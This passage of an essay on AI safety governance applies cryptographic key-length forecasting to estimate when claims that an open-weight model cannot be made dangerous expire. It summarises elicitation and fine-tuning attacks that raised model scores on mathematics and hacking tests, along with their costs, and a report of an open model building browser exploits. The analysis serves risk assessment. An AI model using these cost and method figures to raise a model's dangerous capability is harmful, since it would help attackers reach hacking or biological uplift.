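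The same caution applies to tampering research. Published attacks on filtered models help estimate how much effort an attack takes, but they are poor evidence of the best attack anyone has.

### How the forecasts turned out

Silverman, who worked for RSA Laboratories, disagreed strongly with Lenstra and Verheul. (He also made the argument about spending $10 million on a $10,000 key that Bernstein criticized.) He plotted the largest numbers that people had publicly factored since 1970 and found that they lay close to a straight line:

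digits = 4.23 × (year − 1970) + 23.

For a 768-bit key, which has 232 digits, the line gives 2019. Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues, including Lenstra, factored one ten years earlier, in December 2009. But on the same page, Silverman had also written that 768 bits might be breakable in about ten years, which turned out to be right.

He also quoted a rival formula by the mathematician Richard Brent, based on theory as well as past records:

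year = 13.25 × (digits)^(1/3) + 1928.

The table compares both formulas with what happened, and adds the last year for which Lenstra and Verheul's model recommends each length.

| RSA key | Recommended until | Silverman's line | Brent's formula | First public factoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 bits (232 digits) | 1994 | 2019 | 2009 | 2009 |
| 862 bits (260 digits) | 1997 | 2026 | 2013 | 2026 |
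| 896 bits (270 digits) | 1998 | 2028 | 2014 | 2026 |
| 1,024 bits (309 digits) | 2002 | 2037 | 2018 | None reported by early December 2026 |

Brent's formula gave the right year for factoring a 768-bit number, while Silverman's line was ten years late. For a 260-digit number, Silverman's line gave the right year and Brent's formula was more than a decade too early. Anyone comparing the two methods in 2010 would therefore have chosen Brent's, which did worse afterwards.

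This is partly because public records depend on how hard people try, as Silverman suggested. The record stood at 250 digits from 2020 until 2026, when it was broken twice within 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). An Anthropic researcher set the later record, for a 270-digit number, using Claude and idle GPUs. Newsroom America reports that Claude helped coordinate the computing and did not discover a new algorithm. The six years without a new record were therefore weak evidence that a 270-digit number was out of reach. Similarly, a released model that nobody has publicly made dangerous may have had few serious attackers.

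Lenstra and Verheul's dates are deliberately cautious. Under their model, 1,024-bit keys would be as hard to break until 2002 as DES was in 1982, and nobody publicly broke DES until 1997. In each case in the table, at least 15 years passed between the end of the recommendation and the first public factoring. Silverman read the dates as predictions, which makes them look far too early, and called it "baffling" that 1,024-bit keys would be safe only until 2002. A developer choosing T, the date when an inability claim lapses, needs a similarly cautious date, because Brent's and Silverman's formulas estimate when somebody will succeed, and by then it is too late to stop relying on the claim.

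Silverman's best objection concerned memory. He estimated that the first stage alone of factoring a 1,024-bit number as quickly as the 512-bit one would take about 1.4 billion PCs from the year 2000, each with about 170 gigabytes of memory. He doubted that machines with so much memory would become common, because few applications needed it. Today two H200 chips together have 282 gigabytes of memory, and AI companies buy these chips in huge numbers. Silverman was right that a budget should include memory as well as computing time, but he underestimated how a new industry could make scarce equipment common. Lenstra and Verheul had warned against this kind of argument, calling it wishful thinking to base security on a difficulty that happens to exist at the moment.

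### One large computation, many targets

Lenstra and Verheul's model compares the attacker's resources with the work of breaking one key. That comparison can mislead if the attacker can reuse most of the work to break other keys, as David Adrian and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the 2015 paper that introduced the Logjam attack.

Diffie–Hellman lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. It uses a large prime number that need not be secret, and many servers used the same few primes. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime. For a 512-bit prime, this preparation took researchers a week, after which they could break each connection that used the prime in about a minute. Over 10,000 connections, the average is about two minutes each, including the preparation.

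"Imperfect Forward Secrecy" estimated that the precomputation needed to break Diffie-Hellman key exchange with a 1,024-bit prime was within reach of a state. Doing it for a single prime would have let an eavesdropper read traffic to 18% of popular secure websites. The work would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, more than any company running one of those sites would have thought its own traffic was worth to an attacker, but the attacker could spread the cost across all of them.

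The arithmetic is the same as for a shared modification of a model, where the average cost per user is C/N + d. But Diffie–Hellman has a remedy, because servers can switch to longer or different primes. All downloaded copies of a given open-weight model have the same weights, so every modification works on every copy.

### Quantum computers and official end dates

Lenstra and Verheul left out quantum computers because it was unclear whether anyone could build a useful one. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA with a method known since 1994. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week.

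The saving came entirely from a better plan for using a quantum computer, not from building a better one. The new plan needs a smaller machine but not much less total work, since 20 million qubits for eight hours and a million for a week both come to roughly 160 million qubit-hours. The smaller machine still matters because size is the main obstacle. Low-rank adapters similarly reduce the number of chips an attacker needs for fine-tuning much more than they reduce the amount of computing.

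Standards bodies use such estimates to set dates for retiring older cryptography. In a November 2024 draft, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed discouraging 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallowing RSA and elliptic-curve systems of any key length after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also set 2035 as the date for critical sectors to finish moving to quantum-resistant systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Surfaces 2,000 New Vulnerabilities Highlighting Quantum Threat*. Lenstra and Verheul's calculation, based on hardware prices, happens to give the same 2030 date for 2,048-bit RSA, though it ignores quantum computers.

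Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in early December 2026 in urging a quick transition. An official date gives users years to replace their systems, but it can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

### Codebreaking with AI

Lenstra and Verheul's model assumes steady progress in codebreaking. They acknowledge that a single new idea could invalidate any forecast, as when knapsack systems, a popular family of encryption schemes, were broken in the 1980s. AI may make such ideas easier to find.

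Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature system that NIST was considering as a standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from someone who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack cut the work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, attackers would need 34 years of cheaper computing and growing budgets to gain as much. According to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it.

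Older and better-studied systems have held up much better. For another $100,000 or so, Claude made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the successor to DES, 200 to 800 times faster. That version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and the attack is still completely impractical. Google DeepMind's agents made 1,024-bit RSA cheaper to attack, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Google also published AI-written papers that prove how long the number field sieve takes, which earlier researchers had only estimated. *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the proofs give no reason to change the recommended key lengths.

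Many designs fail even though the mathematical problem underneath them remains hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions, all caused by how the designers had built on the hard problem. Lenstra and Verheul had observed that nearly all real failures come from badly designed systems or weak passwords, and hardly any from short keys. Models trained on filtered data have the same weakness when an attacker leaves the weights unchanged and puts the missing papers in the prompt.

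On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the regular grids of points behind several of NIST's new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, finds no practical threat, because the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest standard versions. But the attack does mean that if designers made these systems larger in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

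### What carries over to released models

Lenstra and Verheul's explicit list of assumptions is the most useful part of their work to copy. A reader who thinks that computing power will double every two years can change one number and get a new key length. Readers can't adjust OpenAI's assumptions about gpt-oss in this way, because OpenAI didn't give a time limit, an end date or a rate at which the attacker's resources would grow.

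A developer could also assume that the attacker's budget grows during the life of the claim. If budgets double every ten years, a $1 million attacker has about $1.15 million after two years. Cheaper computing and better methods are likely to matter far more than this small increase, but developers would have to measure the rates of both on AI models.

The way cryptographers calculate an attacker's work doesn't carry over to open-weight models. If nobody finds a shortcut, guessing a 90-bit key takes about 2^89 attempts, whoever the attacker is. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts in the main systems, and they agree on what counts as success, since an attacker either has the key or doesn't. There is no formula for how much capability someone can add to an open-weight model for $1 million, and the model can become more dangerous by degrees.

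A released model also has no equivalent of key length. A designer who is unsure about the attacker can use a 128-bit key instead of a 90-bit one, which multiplies the attacker's work by about 270 billion and adds almost no burden for users. Lengthening an RSA key is less practical, since tripling the length makes it 9 to 27 times slower to use, but it is still an option. The defence by Glarou and Jaggi made a filtered model about 20 times harder to retrain, which is like adding a little over four bits to a symmetric key. In the 2026 calculation, an error of six months in the assumed doubling time of computing would more than cancel that gain.

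Cryptographers can also replace a weak system for future messages. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining systems with different mathematical foundations, and making each one easy to replace. A model developer can follow the first recommendation by leaving a large margin below the dangerous threshold, but can't replace copies people have already downloaded.

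CIRG also asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they devoted to each. Model developers could do this for their own attacks without publishing instructions for carrying them out. A report that three methods failed, each after $200,000 of computing and two months of work by five specialists, would show readers how much effort the claim had withstood.

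## How the budget needed falls after release

The weights in a downloaded copy never change, but the cost of making them dangerous does. Let C(t) be the cost, at time t, of the cheapest modification that takes a released model above the threshold H. An inability claim holds only while C(t) is greater than the attacker budget B. The cost breaks down roughly as

C(t) = p(t) × F(t) + D(t) + L(t),

where F is the amount of computing the modification needs, p is the price of a unit of computing, D is the cost of data and L is the cost of skilled labour. Cheaper chips reduce p, and more efficient training reduces F. A new elicitation method can also reduce F, often suddenly, and may allow a modification that nobody could have made before at any price. Stronger models reduce D and L, because they can write training data and do the engineering.

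OpenAI considered this problem when it tested gpt-oss. One of the two questions in its paper was how much scores could rise with stronger elicitation, and how easily others could apply it after release. But OpenAI could only try the methods it had in mid-2025.

### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that from 2023 to 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). It hardly moved until mid-2024, then rose quickly as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The group's earlier estimate, in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), implies that the price of a computation halves roughly every 30 months.

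Those are purchase prices, but most modifiers would rent, and rents also depend on demand for the chips. Rents did not fall steadily during 2026. In early September the H100, a chip from 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). By late November the price had fallen to $2.95. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, so rents may fall further.

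The total supply of computing is growing much faster than its price is falling. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That rate overstates how fast attacks get cheaper because it includes increased spending. If performance per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, spending grew about 1.7-fold. The extra chips also don't necessarily help a modifier who needs hundreds at once. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

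The cost of attacks that rely on running the model many times may fall faster than the cost of attacks that rely on training. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents with the 2.6-fold growth in its raw computing power over the same period. A unit of raw computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, mostly because newer chips suit that work better.

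### More efficient training

The best-known estimate of how fast training efficiency improves comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two later estimates, which give halving times of 6 and 7½ months. The three agree well, but the first is now dated because its data end before the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

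The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models seems to have started falling faster in early 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, here a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

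This doesn't mean that attacks are getting cheaper seven times faster, because the trend in loss reflects both higher spending on training runs and more efficient training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed gains all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve may not last. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, where a well-equipped modifier would do much of the work. OpenAI's newest methods are also secret, so modifiers will benefit from them only after somebody publishes them, or indirectly, by using the stronger models those methods produce.

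Some estimates of efficiency gains are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Matching an existing capability is closer to a modifier's situation than advancing the frontier is. But the estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers appear to have made up for inefficient training with huge amounts of compute, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

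At the scale of a small attack, progress looks slower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, slightly less than the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, halving every 13 months. This fits with Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which points out that many past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones.

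### Old weights, higher scores

New elicitation methods can raise a model's capability much faster than training efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

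OpenAI used a small sample of text, and the switch to a different tokenizer may have distorted the comparison. Even so, the measurements suggest that a developer who had released a model like GPT-4o in 2024, after testing it with the best methods of the day, would have missed much of what people could later get from it.

Open-weight models provide more direct evidence. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in September 2024, solved 8 of the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME 2024 (26.7%). In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models and made it think longer before answering (*s1*). It then solved 17 (56.7%). Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 49.0% to 59.6%. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $21 at $3 per GPU-hour.

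Most of the effort went into the data. The researchers picked the 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave the model a score of only 36.7% on the mathematics problems, compared with the 50% it reached with the selected examples without the extra thinking time.

In the same month, DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model and six older open-weight models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. If the examples averaged 4,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, training this model took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly $2,600 of H100 time at 40% of peak speed. This excludes the cost of developing R1 and generating the examples.

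DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a stronger model's help, and it reached 47.0%. The new method was therefore useful by itself, but the data from R1 led to a score 26 points higher. A modifier in 2024 could not have obtained that data, because R1 did not exist yet.

Hacking scores have also risen as scaffolds improved. On InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of high-school hacking challenges, two research teams reported 29% and 72% in 2024. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues) reported 95% that December, using ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts. The teams used different closed models, so scaffolding explains only part of the rise. Wei and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder is better evidence of scaffolding's effect because the weights stayed the same.

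| Model and release date | Later attempt | Test | Before | After | Computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, September 2024 | 1,000 examples, January 2025 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% | About $21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, September 2024 | Distillation from R1, January 2025 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% (Instruct version) | 72.6% | Perhaps $2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, November 2024 | Self-written instructions, 2025 | Hacking contest | 58% | Over 81% | Under $36 |

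All of these gains came within about a year of the release. Nobody appears to have published a test of the best late-2026 methods on a large open-weight model from 2024 or 2025, such as gpt-oss-120b, in a dangerous domain. The closest evidence is from *PostTrainBench*, where the best agent's score rose from 23.2 in March 2026 to 39.0 in November on the same four small base models. A developer who had treated the March result as the most an agent could achieve would have been wrong within eight months. However, the benchmark covers harmless skills and very small models, so it is weak evidence of how fast a dangerous skill would improve in a large one.

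### A projection

Suppose that raising a model to the threshold costs $20 million at release, and the developer claims that it withstands an attacker with $1 million. Suppose also that the compute needed halves every 8 months and the price of computing halves every 30. The rates add, so the cost halves every

1 / (1/8 + 1/30) ≈ 6.3 months.

The cost has to fall 20-fold, which takes log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 halvings, or about 27 months. For a model released in December 2026, the claim would become false around March 2029.

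The next table varies the rates. The last column shows how long the safety margin would last at those rates if a developer had tested a model with three times the claimed budget.

| Assumption | Cost halves every | $20 million falls to $1 million in | A threefold margin lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only chip prices fall, halving every 30 months | 30 months | 130 months | 48 months |
| Small-scale training progress, flat rents | 13 months | 56 months | 21 months |
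| Compute needed halves every 8 months, flat rents | 8 months | 35 months | 13 months |
| Original assumptions | 6.3 months | 27 months | 10 months |
| Same, with Epoch AI's newer chip estimate | 5.7 months | 25 months | 9 months |
| Catch-up progress of 16-fold a year | 2.7 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Catch-up progress of 60-fold a year | 1.9 months | 8 months | 3 months |

The date depends far more on the assumed rate of training progress than on the price of chips. Replacing the older chip estimate with the newer one brings the date forward by only two or three months, while the range for training progress runs from eight months to more than four years.

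These figures treat the whole $20 million as computing costs. If the attack instead needed $12 million of computing and $8 million of expert-written data and skilled labour, the computing would cost about $600,000 after 27 months, but the total would still be $8.6 million. The claim would hold until something replaced the experts too, which is likely to be hardest in biology. D and L could stay high for years and then drop within weeks of a new model's release.

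A smooth curve also hides the effect of new methods. Reasoning training gave modifiers a new way to improve Qwen2.5, rather than making the earlier ways slightly cheaper every month. Once somebody had published the method, it cost $21 to use.

### Whether the rates apply to fixed weights

Most published rates describe developers who train from scratch. Each new training run can use a better architecture, better pretraining data and a different number of parameters. Someone modifying an old model keeps its architecture and most of what it learned from its original data, but can still benefit from better fine-tuning data and better optimisation. If the 12-fold data gain in Patel and Han's experiments were the only gain that carried over, the compute needed would halve about every 20 months instead of every 13. Even that rate assumes that better fine-tuning data helps as much as better pretraining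 data.

The price of using AI has fallen much more slowly for a fixed model than for a given level of performance. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline of about 52% a year after adjusting for quality, but the posted price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. Most of the saving came from switching to newer and better models. A modifier who keeps the old weights doesn't get that saving, although running them privately on better chips might save more than the posted prices suggest.

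There may also be a limit to how much further training can improve the old weights. DeepSeek's distilled models are a useful test because DeepSeek trained them all on the same examples from R1. On GPQA Diamond, the versions of Qwen with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 33.8%, 49.1%, 59.1% and 62.1%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 65.2%, and R1 scored 71.5%. The small models improved but still scored below the large ones. If H were 70% on this test, that training would have made none of the older models dangerous, and making it cheaper would not have changed the result.

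A ceiling of this kind probably comes more from limits on reasoning than from limits on storage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore hold about 14 billion bits, which they think is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. A modifier who wants to add knowledge of one narrow field should have plenty of room for it, and can give the model a search tool for the rest. The ability to work through a long problem without losing track may be much harder to add to a small model.

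However, nobody can determine a model's ceiling by inspecting its weights. The best score so far is only a lower bound, and in 2024 many people would have guessed a ceiling for 32-billion-parameter models well below what one reached in January 2025. A developer who relies on a ceiling therefore needs evidence that several methods, preferably including training on data from a much stronger model, all stop raising scores at about the same level.

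Even with a firm ceiling, an attacker could still get a dangerous model by training an equal one from scratch. The cost of doing so falls as training improves, and the published rates do apply to it. Training gpt-oss-120b with its original methods takes about $6.3 million of GPU time at $3 an hour. If the compute needed has halved every eight months since August 2025, a new model of the same quality would cost a quarter as much by December 2026, or about $1.6 million. The claim about the released weights could still be true then, but it would give little protection against an attacker with $2 million.

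### When newer open models overtake the old one

A developer could reply that nobody will bother to modify an old model once better ones are free, and in hacking this is often right. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a recent open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. An attacker who can download GLM 5.3 has no obvious reason to spend $1 million improving the hacking skills of gpt-oss, which failed every unaided test on OpenAI's emulated networks.

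The newer model makes the old claim less important, but the claim is still false if a modifier could now raise the old model above H for less than B, and anyone who still relies on it is making a mistake. A hospital might have chosen the old model because of the claim, or a regulator might have used it as a precedent. Another developer might use the old model as a safe baseline for its own release, and a series of releases that each add a small increase over the last can end above the threshold.

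An old model can also remain the easiest one to misuse. Newer models are often larger, so retraining them takes more connected chips. They may also be safer in one domain but more dangerous in another. If developers start filtering biology out of their pretraining data, an unfiltered model from 2025 could be the best starting point for a biological attack long after it has become useless for hacking. If governments or companies stop releasing the weights of powerful models, no newer open model will replace the last one.

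The objection does help decide where to spend money on tests. A developer can stop testing an old model in a given domain once a newer open-weight model is clearly both more dangerous and cheaper to modify. The developer should then mark the claim as lapsed, because nobody is checking whether it still holds.

### Giving the claim a period of validity

The period of validity is the time from release to T, during which an inability claim is meant to hold. Its length should depend on the margin and on how fast the attack's cost is likely to fall. A threefold margin lasts ten months under the original assumptions, but only four with 16-fold catch-up progress. Since nobody knows which rate applies to a particular set of weights, a developer with a threefold margin might promise six months and plan a retest after three. If a claim is meant to last two years, the attack would have to cost about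 $14 million at release to stay above $1 million for that long under the original assumptions.

Retests can also replace borrowed rates with a measured one. Take the earlier example of a model that scored 40 points after a $100,000 attack, gained 4 points each time the budget doubled, and had a projected score of 53 at $1 million against a threshold of 60. A year later, the developer spends another $100,000 on the same weights, using the best methods, data and agents then available, and reaches 48. The extra 8 points are worth two doublings, so $100,000 now does what $400,000 did at release. An attacker with $1 million can therefore do what $4 million did then, which the original line puts at

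40 + 4 × log₂(4,000,000 / 100,000) ≈ 61 points.

The projected result is above the threshold, so the developer should either withdraw the claim or pay for a full test to check the projection. The small retest used a tenth of the claimed budget and required no assumption about general algorithmic progress. A small retest could still miss a method that works only with large budgets, so an occasional test at the full budget is worth the money.

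A retest should keep the original dollar budget and let everything else change. Repeating the original attack with the same data and number of steps will produce the original score, because the weights haven't changed. Testers should use current chip prices, the strongest open-weight agent, and training data written by the best models available to an attacker. They should also search for modified versions of the model that other people have already published, which may be free and better than what the testers could make themselves.

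Some events should end the claim before the date arrives. A developer could commit at release to withdrawing it if:

- anyone, inside or outside the company, takes the model above H for less than B;
- a small retest implies that the full budget would now reach H;
- a new elicitation method produces a large jump on similar models, and the developer has not tested it on this one within, say, 30 days;
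- a newly available model can supply data or expert judgement that the original budget treated as expensive;
- the developer misses a scheduled retest.

Companies lose interest in old products, so without the last condition a claim could stay in force just because nobody had checked it. Outsiders have the same weights, so they can check the first condition themselves if the developer has published H and a way to measure it.

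Withdrawing the claim can't bring back the weights, but ending official distribution can make a model much harder to get, as Casper and colleagues point out. The developer can remove its own downloads, ask hosting sites to do the same, and tell companies that have built products on the model. It should also warn the people who would have to deal with an attack, which for a hacking claim means the maintainers of widely used software, who may need to patch faster. For a biology claim, they include companies that make DNA to order, which may need to screen orders more carefully.
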